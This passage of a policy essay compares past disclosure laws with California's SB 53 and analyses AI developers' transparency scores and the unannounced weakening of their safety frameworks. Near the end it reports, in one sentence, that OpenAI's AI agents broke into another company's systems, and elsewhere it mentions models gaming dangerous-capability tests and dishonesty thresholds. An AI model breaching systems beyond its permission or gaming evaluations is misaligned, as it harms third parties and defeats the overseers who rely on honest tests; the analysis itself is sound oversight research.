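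The violation data are the weak point. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 per cent of health-based violations to the national database. If violations at larger systems became less likely to reach the database after 1998, part of the measured improvement would reflect missing reports rather than fewer violations. Earlier research had also found that some water systems timed or placed their samples to avoid detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not test for this nationally because they would have needed paper records from more than 46,000 systems. They could test whether utilities reduced the violations that customers notice most by increasing others, which is possible because more disinfectant kills more microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer. They found no evidence of this.

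Self-reported figures are a bigger problem with the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 and which requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release each year. Reported releases fell substantially over the following decade, and supporters of disclosure often cite the fall. But factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimating method can lower the reported figure even if actual releases stay the same. A factory can also switch to a harmful chemical that is not on the list. Because the requirement took effect across the whole country at once, there is no obvious group of similar but exempt factories to use as a comparison. The inventory may well have reduced pollution, but the reported totals alone can't show by how much.

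### Restaurant grades and a missed outbreak

For years the best-known evidence for disclosure came from Los Angeles County, which in January 1998 began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display to customers. In 2003 Phillip Leslie and Ginger Zhe Jin reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 per cent. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders, from 1995 to 1999.

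*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, mostly through contaminated eggs, and was dying down just as the grades appeared. The rest of California was a poor comparison because the north had largely escaped the outbreak. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella cases fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by about 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

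Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the 2003 method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The method still showed an apparent drop of about 24 per cent in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, compared with about 27 per cent for Los Angeles.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they also reported that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, the comparison that matters most given where the outbreak was.

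Restaurant grades may still prevent illness. Hospital admissions for food poisoning are few and come in clusters, and Ho and colleagues concluded that methods careful enough to avoid false alarms cannot detect even a substantial effect. They did not dispute Jin and Leslie's other two findings, that inspection scores rose and customers paid attention to them. But scores may have risen partly because inspectors were generous. Ho's earlier article *Fudging the Nudge*, based on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems in how cities graded restaurants.

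Better evidence that customers respond comes from San Francisco, where researchers worked with the review site Yelp to display the city's hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that intentions to buy fell by 12 per cent at low-scoring restaurants relative to others, and by a further 9 per cent once Yelp added a warning to the worst restaurants' pages. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second one. As with the mines, the information was already public, and people acted on it once it was easier to see.

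Nearly 30 jurisdictions introduced restaurant grades after the 2003 study, and people cited its illness figure in 61 per cent of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues found. Nobody had re-examined the figure in 16 years. Legislators who hear that disclosure works should probably ask whether anyone has re-examined the evidence.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania began publishing both. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, but they could adjust only for what was in the records, and a surgeon who meets a patient usually knows more than the records show.

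A surgeon's published death rate can fall even as more patients die. In an invented example, a surgeon sees 100 patients, 20 of them very ill. With surgery, 1 per cent of the healthier patients and 10 per cent of the very ill ones die. Without it, 15 per cent of the very ill die. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 2.8 patients die on average, and the published death rate is 2.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns away the very ill, the published rate, which counts only patients who had surgery, falls to 1 per cent, but 3.8 of the 100 patients die on average.

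In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) looked for this effect in the records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing New York and Pennsylvania with other states. Earlier studies had found dramatic improvements in New York, but mostly among patients who had surgery, whom surgeons could select. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed all patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery.

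After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were 2 to 5 per cent less ill than before, relative to other states, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart-attack patients were no less ill. Surgeons performed more bypasses on healthier patients, who gained no measurable benefit. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points. The very ill became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, as supporters of report cards had hoped, but costs rose and health got worse overall. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

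Only two states published these report cards, so any other change in their cardiac care at the time could distort the result. But a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite supports the result. In it, 63 per cent of heart surgeons admitted that they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 resembles SB 53 more closely than these other laws do. It covers AI, depends on companies to describe their own systems, and sets no minimum level of safety or fairness for them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. The department's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explains that an employer may not use an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer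 must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination law, but under Local Law 144 an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

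For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Nobody routinely checks that description. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that its tool falls outside it, or might have seen the audit and chosen to keep it private. The researchers, who called this "null compliance", could count the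 employers that complied but could not tell how many of the others had broken the law.

Employers also had a reason not to publish their results, because a bad one could help someone sue them for discrimination. The fine for not publishing could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit could cost much more. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The researchers concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination.

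The city relied on complaints to find violations, but job seekers can't complain about a tool no one has told them about. Consumer Reports was one of the organisations behind the study, and its account, *New Research*, adds that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the documents employers did publish.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems when they reviewed the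 same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the recommended changes.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, which more than two years of mandatory disclosure had evidently not shown.

### When disclosure changes conduct

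Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offered an explanation for such differences in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They argued that disclosure works only if people receive the information while they are making a decision, understand it and choose differently because of it. The company then has to notice the change and respond by improving instead of by hiding the problem. Ho and colleagues note that restaurant grades were the book's model because a letter grade is simple and customers see it as they decide where to eat.

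This explains the mines and Yelp well. Investors and diners saw the information at the right time, and their reactions hurt the companies. In New York City, the first step in the chain failed because job seekers rarely received any information. The last step failed with the surgeons, since turning away very ill patients was an easier way to improve a score than operating better.

The chain does not explain what happened at the water utilities, whose customers did very little. A yearly report comes too late for most household decisions. Research by the economist Michelle Marcus, described in Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions*, found that households bought more bottled water only if they were told about a problem immediately. If Baker and colleagues are right that the utilities learned from their own reports, a disclosure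 rule can work even if hardly anyone outside reads them.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more sceptical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) they argued that people mostly don't read the disclosures they receive, or don't understand or use the ones they read. Each new notice also competes with the others for attention. Legislators keep requiring more because a disclosure law looks like action, costs the public budget little and offends few people. When introducing Bennear and Olmstead's *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, the think tank Resources for the Future likewise wrote that environmental disclosure programmes aim to improve performance without a large administrative burden on the federal government.

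Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies most strongly to documents for ordinary consumers, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. The mine and water results still hold because neither depends on busy people reading a long document. But they also explain why a legislature might pass a disclosure law without much evidence that it will work, and that explanation applies to AI as well.

The cases also differ in who produced the figures and whether anyone enforced a standard:

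| | Who produced the figures | Outside standard behind them | Easiest way to look better without improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Government inspectors | Federal safety rules | Persuade inspectors to be lenient |
| Drinking water | Mostly the utilities | Federal health standards | Sample at a favourable time or place |
| Restaurants | Government inspectors | Local hygiene rules | Persuade inspectors to be lenient |
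| Heart surgery | Hospitals, with the state's adjustments | No limit on death rates | Turn away the sickest patients |
| Hiring tools | Auditors whom the employers hired | None in the law itself | Decide that the law does not apply |
| SB 53 | The developers | None; developers must follow their own frameworks | Choose easier tests or set higher thresholds |

Mining companies and water suppliers had to publicise violations of rules that a government already enforced. Readers did not have to judge how much dust or how many bacteria were too much, because the rules already defined what counted as a violation. The studies therefore measured what publicity adds to an enforced standard, and they can't show what it would achieve alone. The two laws without such a standard, on heart surgery and hiring, had the most discouraging results. Five cases are too few to prove that the standard made the difference,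 and they differ in many other ways. Still, anyone who cites the mine or water results in support of SB 53 should explain why they would carry over to a law that sets no limits of its own.

### How frontier AI compares

Disclosures are easier to check when they come from only a few companies. A small team can read every safety framework and model report, whereas the students in New York City had to search hundreds of websites. The thresholds for computation and revenue also leave less room for interpretation than a test of whether software outweighs a manager's opinion. Outsiders may have to estimate how much computation went into a model, but from 2027 New York's public list of large developers will show which companies accept that the law covers them.

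Null compliance could still occur under California's law, because developers themselves interpret the clause on deceptive models. If the state's first yearly summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether none happened or every company interpreted that clause narrowly.

The small number of companies also makes the law's effects very hard to measure. Researchers could compare 151 mine owners with hundreds of others, or thousands of water systems with thousands more. There are only a handful of leading American AI developers, and they operate under the same state laws, so there is no good comparison group. They are also changing for many other reasons. Evaluators will have to rely mostly on individual cases.

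Counting disasters will not show whether a law works either. Suppose harmful events happen independently and a law reduces their number by 20 per cent. A researcher making a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 350 events before the law and 280 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, and even that was not enough, because one bad batch of eggs can cause dozens of admissions, so they are not independent. If AI caused a catastrophe every 20 years, it would take 7,000 years to observe the 350 events needed before the law.

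The mining rule suggests that it is better to report warnings before anyone gets hurt. An imminent danger order becomes public within days, possibly before any accident has happened. Under SB 53, developers mostly report incidents after harm has occurred, and they do so confidentially. A legislature could widen the definition of a reportable incident to include near misses, such as a theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone.

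The case for also publishing each near miss under the company's name is less clear. Government inspectors issue the danger orders, so a mine owner can't avoid one by not looking for hazards. AI developers discover most of their own incidents, and a developer that expects a scandal after every report may search less carefully. Confidential reporting is easier to defend for near misses than for the results of a planned test.

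Frontier AI has no agreed measure of danger comparable to a contaminant limit. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, so an investor or an official can't easily tell a worrying result from an ordinary one, or compare two companies. A common score would help but could repeat the problem with the surgeons. If the state published a single number for how much each model helps with a biological weapon, developers could train their models to do badly on that test. Thorough testing would also worsen a developer's score, because a developer that spends months trying to draw out dangerous behaviour will find more of it than one that spends an afternoon, much as a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients loses more of them. Any comparison would need to show how thoroughly each company tested.

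Customers are unlikely to put pressure on AI developers as diners did on restaurants in San Francisco, because AI customers bear so little of the risk of catastrophe. Investors could put some pressure on a publicly traded developer, as they did on the mine owners, if they can recognise bad news in a model report.

The water utilities are the more hopeful comparison. A developer that has to describe who reviews a release, or how it guards its weights, may discover that nobody reviews releases or that its security has gaps. This benefit should be greatest at companies that had no such process before, and smaller at those already publishing frameworks voluntarily. But an AI developer can rewrite its own thresholds, which a utility could not do with the legal limit on bacteria in its water.

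That leaves officials and researchers as the main outside readers, and New York City shows how little official review can achieve. By the comptroller's count, the department noticed at most one in 17 of the possible problems in the documents it chose to review. In the earlier invented example, a report on an AI model would be worth about 0.03 to a government that acted on one warning in 17, less than the 0.2 it cost to prepare and read. Model reports are also harder to judge than bias audits, which mostly contain a few ratios in a prescribed form.

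Outside researchers noticed the trouble with Local Law 144 well before the comptroller's audit, which came out almost two and a half years after enforcement began. The students had collected their evidence within about five months. They could do this because employers had to publish their documents. Researchers can examine safety frameworks and model reports in the same way, but if California's officials overlook something in an incident report or a summary of risk from internal use, hardly anyone else will be able to notice.

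## What AI developers' published documents reveal

Researchers began scoring AI developers' public documents in 2023, before any law required the companies to publish them. The largest developers disclose less than half of what the researchers look for, and their safety frameworks leave them free to decide most of the difficult questions later. When they revise a framework, they weaken far more commitments than they strengthen, and often don't say clearly which ones are different. There is little evidence yet on whether SB 53 has changed any of this.

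Such scores do not show whether a company is safe. A developer that honestly describes its poor security could score higher than one that has excellent security but publishes nothing about it. But the wording of a framework now matters more, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow what they have written.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, such as how much computation it used in the final training run or which risks it considered. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people independently scored each of 13 companies. The pairs agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 points and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct the results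 or publish more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. That edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The original 100 | Researchers searched public documents |
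| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The same 100 | Companies wrote reports for the Index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers searched for the other six |

Changes in method explain much of the apparent sharp rise in transparency and its later fall almost back to where it started. In 2024, the companies' reports included previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators per company. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report. Of the other 16, one replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports on six of these 16 themselves. An AI agent searching the same sources found relevant material they had missed on about 13 indicators per company. They added what it found, but may still have missed more.

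The Index's questions became harder too. A company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, and now has to list the ones it specifically trained the model for. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), said the indicators would change as the industry did. These changes keep the Index relevant, but only nine indicators can still be compared directly over time.

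The 2025 Index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored low. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six or fewer. IBM's rise to 95 shows that a company could answer the new questions. But IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build, and a frontier developer has more to lose by explaining its methods.

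The overall average is not very useful for judging SB 53, because companies scored worst on subjects such as training data, which the act does not make them publish. The indicators on risk are closer to what the law covers. Wan and colleagues found that of the 13 companies:

- eight described how they protect their models' weights from theft
- seven published thresholds for unacceptable risk
- five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks
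- four tested for risks before release and published the results at release (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI)
- three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked

Those figures are a good baseline for measuring SB 53's effect because they describe models that the researchers selected in May 2025. If the law works as intended, the next edition should show more large developers publishing risk results at release. Comparing companies by their test results is still difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that results on standard benchmarks for responsible AI are still rare for frontier models.

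Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of the model's risks. This fits the theory that firms disclose more when buyers want the information. The Index scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported safety group, and all five ranked in the middle. They seem to want to avoid a bad ranking but to have little reason to seek a very good one.

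### What companies commit to in their frameworks

A company can publish a safety framework that promises almost nothing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much 12 companies had promised in theirs. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for every score so that readers could dispute it.

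Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. These scores depend heavily on the standard of comparison, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field.

Their "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, is more informative. If one company had perfect audits and no thresholds, and another had the reverse, each might score 50 per cent, but the ceiling would be 100. The actual ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median. Immature science can't explain that gap, since at least one competitor had already made each of the missing commitments. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the ceiling was 75 per cent and the median 20.

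All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most companies also wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development. If a company has written only that it may pause, the state will struggle to show that the company broke the law by continuing development.

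METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a more favorable picture of the same 12 companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The two studies are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy contained each element, while Stelling and colleagues asked how far an outsider could hold the company to it. An official who checked only that a framework covered all ten matters listed in SB 53 would get a result closer to METR's.

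Companies may do more or less than they write, and any set of weights involves judgment. The scores also go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored highest.

### Who has published what

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version up to July 2026 that could still be found, and all of them come from the same 12 companies.

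This count shows which companies kept a voluntary promise, not which ones comply with SB 53. Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA had published no new version of their frameworks since February 2025, but the act requires a yearly review, which a company can complete without changing its framework. Some of these companies may also fall below the act's thresholds for computation or revenue. Until New York publishes its list of large developers, outsiders can't be sure how many frameworks there should be.

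Counting published documents would be even less informative in Europe. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies they studied had signed the EU's code in full, and xAI had signed part of it. But signatories may have to publish only summaries, so a company with no public document hasn't necessarily broken its commitments.

Some documents seem to exist because of the law. Anthropic issued a new Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI issued a new framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. The compliance framework's passage on updates follows SB 53 almost word for word. If the compliance framework is the document California can enforce, Anthropic could weaken the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its legal promise, as long as it didn't mislead anyone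 about the change.

### How to trace a commitment

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked how much a reader could learn about a revision from the company's own account of it. The account might be a blog post, a list of changes, or a redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked. The method has four steps:

1. List every commitment in the old version. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" to "may".
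2. Find the matching passage in the new version. Record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Then list any commitments that are new.
3. Decide whether each change is material. It is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the duty is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force does not count.
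4. Look for each material change in the company's account. Zhu calls it announced if a reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction, including when the company describes a whole class of changes and gives their direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment or its general area without giving the direction or substance, and silent if the account does neither.

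Suppose a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *S* are silent and *P* partly announced. The silent revision rate then has two versions:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

### Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Zhu found that only nine of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 survived without a material change. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four and added 26 new ones, making 86 material changes. It announced 28 of these changes, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 67 per cent if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 31 per cent if they are not (the lenient rate).

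The best-known change is one that Anthropic announced. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became as capable as one that required a higher security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had met that standard. Under version 3.0, it commits to delay as needed when clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic said in a public post that it was replacing its unilateral commitments with more realistic ones.

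The company was less clear about when it would test its models. Version 2.2 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) or after six months of other improvements. Version 3.0 replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. The post gave the new schedule but did not mention that the fourfold trigger was gone, so Zhu counted this change as partly announced.

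Anthropic had also promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, but it dropped that promise without saying so. It moved its plans for security audits to the compliance framework in a less detailed form, and didn't refer readers there in its account of the revision.

The rate gives all changes equal weight, so giving up a promise to pause counts the same as dropping a list. Anthropic was open about the most important change, and the rate does not mean that it hid two-thirds of the revision. But its account omitted 27 of the changes, despite being by far the longest in the study at more than 14,000 words.

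### The other revisions

Zhu traced 12 revisions by seven companies. Eight came with an account from the company:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
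| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left these out of the rates. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

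Companies that wrote more about their revisions were not reliably clearer. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each wrote only about 300 words on their 2026 revisions, yet one had the highest strict rate in the study and the other had the lowest. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unannounced, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Only eight of the 230 were relocations, and excluding them doesn't change the percentage. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access for model releases. It kept only a clause letting it use outside evaluators at its discretion, and didn't mention the removal in any of the 12 items in its list of changes.

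The 75 per cent figure leaves out new commitments, which makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were. The 12 revisions added 173 commitments, and with these included, weakening makes up about 48 per cent of all material changes. Meta weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. Counting changes can't show whether a company's commitments became weaker overall, because a new reporting step may not make up for a lost commitment to stop.

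According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), another scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, similarly found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, and it gave no company more than a C+. Its evaluators probably read many of the same documents, so this is only partly independent support.

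Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were not clearly announced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were nearly the same, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies tended to say that a section had changed without saying that it had become weaker. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be more interested in what is new.

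### How far to trust the numbers

The study's biggest weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the data. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding with a rulebook Zhu had written. Zhu then corrected the results, knowing what the study was meant to show. Claude models also did the re-runs and blind re-coding meant to check the work.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, a distinction that is hard to draw and that affects the strict rate. Still, the choice of coder made little difference to the strict rate for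 the sample, which was 52 and 55 per cent under the other models' codes and 58 per cent under Zhu's.

The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. A second person coding a hundred of these changes would do more to settle the matter than another run by a model, and Zhu has released the materials needed to do it.

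The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a company changes three related commitments in one section and describes the change only in general terms, the strict method counts three failures. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, and treated a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. Nobody has measured the same rates for other industries' safety documents, so it is unclear whether these are unusually high.

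SB 53 makes large developers justify material changes, but the strict rate provides no evidence that this duty made revisions clearer. The rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five completed after it. This increase is only very weak evidence that the duty failed. Only two companies had revisions in both periods, and Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48. The overall rate for the later period also excludes four revisions that Anthropic published with redlines between April and July 2026. Including them would have lowered it, since readers of a redline can see every edit.

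### A duty to list each change

A company can justify a revision to its framework in general terms without telling readers which commitments it changed. The EU's code goes a little further by asking for a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, but a company could satisfy that with general statements too. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text.

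Zhu's test of a redline supports the idea. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it made five material changes and published a redline that marked all of them. It also published two short written accounts, but neither clearly identified two of the five changes. Readers could see those two edits in the redline, but Anthropic published nothing explaining whether they strengthened or weakened its commitments. A list stating the direction of each change would be easier to read than a redline, but more prone to error. Requiring both would add little work, since a company has to compare the two versions anyway to know what it changed.

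The company would still decide which changes are material and whether each one strengthens or weakens a rule, and it might describe a weaker rule as a clarification. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of AI progress. In September 2025 it replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Someone at the company may have sincerely believed that the new wording was sharper. A public list of changes would at least give critics a specific claim to dispute.

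Readers also need the old text to check what changed. Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes across four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company can check the list. Companies replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in 2025 Meta deleted a few words from its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. A law that requires a list of changes should also require companies to keep every version public and dated.

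Auditors and officials would probably benefit most. An auditor who works only from the current framework will treat a weakened promise as the normal standard. The EU's AI Office is better placed than most because signatories must send it each update within five business days, so it could compile the lists of changes itself. But a list published after the fact doesn't stop a company from weakening its promises. Legislators who want to prevent that would need to require advance notice or set a minimum standard.

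### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose a specific promise gains a developer 1 unit of goodwill and has a 10 per cent chance of being broken, while a vague one gains nothing and has a 1 per cent chance. If the bad publicity from a broken promise loses the developer 5 units, the specific promise is worth 0.5 units on average and the vague one −0.05, so the developer will be specific. If a new law raises the loss to 20 units, the specific promise is worth −1 and the vague one −0.2, so the developer does better to be vague. With these invented numbers, the switch comes when the loss is about 11 units. SB 53's fines may not raise the loss that far, though a public lawsuit might.

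A few changes seem to fit this argument. Until June 2026, xAI's rule was to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI replaced that threshold with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria with a margin of safety. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining that it was aligning the schedule with its regulatory obligations. A legal minimum seems to have replaced Microsoft's stronger voluntary promise.

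However, companies were loosening their commitments well before they faced any penalty in California. In Anthropic's revision of October 2024, 82 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, as did 94 per cent in OpenAI's revision of April 2025. Across all 12 revisions, the share of such changes that weakened commitments was 78 per cent before SB 53 took effect and 72 per cent afterwards.

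Competition may explain more than the law does about why developers attach conditions to their safety commitments. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind allows itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released, and Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has a lead. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards. This could happen even if the promises were enforceable.

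Companies can also have good reasons to drop a number. A twofold acceleration in AI progress, for example, is a precise figure, but it is of little use if nobody can reliably measure the pace of progress. A study that counted every dropped number as evasion would overstate the problem.

Published documents could provide better evidence. Zhu's published data record which aspect of each commitment changed, so someone could check whether companies have been replacing "will" with "may" more often since January 2026. Someone could also compare Anthropic's two documents, which make promises on the same subject but have different legal standing. The old policy said that Anthropic expected security audits to include sampling-based checks of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. The compliance framework says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The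 newer wording is firmer about whether reviews happen but vaguer about what they involve, which suggests that a useful study would have to score a promise's strength and detail separately.

The most direct test would be whether developers soften similar promises in their next revisions if California penalises another company for breaking its framework, or if the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework goes against OpenAI. Researchers could also compare Europe, whose code requires signatories to define measurable risk levels, with California, where SB 53 does not. If companies keep measurable risk levels where a regulator requires them and drop them elsewhere, legislators who want enforceable promises should also set a minimum for how specific those promises must be.

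## Two tests of California's law in 2026

Two events at OpenAI tested SB 53 in its first year. In February a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety framework, which the act had made binding five weeks earlier. In July OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into another company's systems. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. The watchdog group could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both its promises and its test results, but outsiders learned about the July breach almost entirely by other means.

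### The safeguards promised for GPT-5.3-Codex

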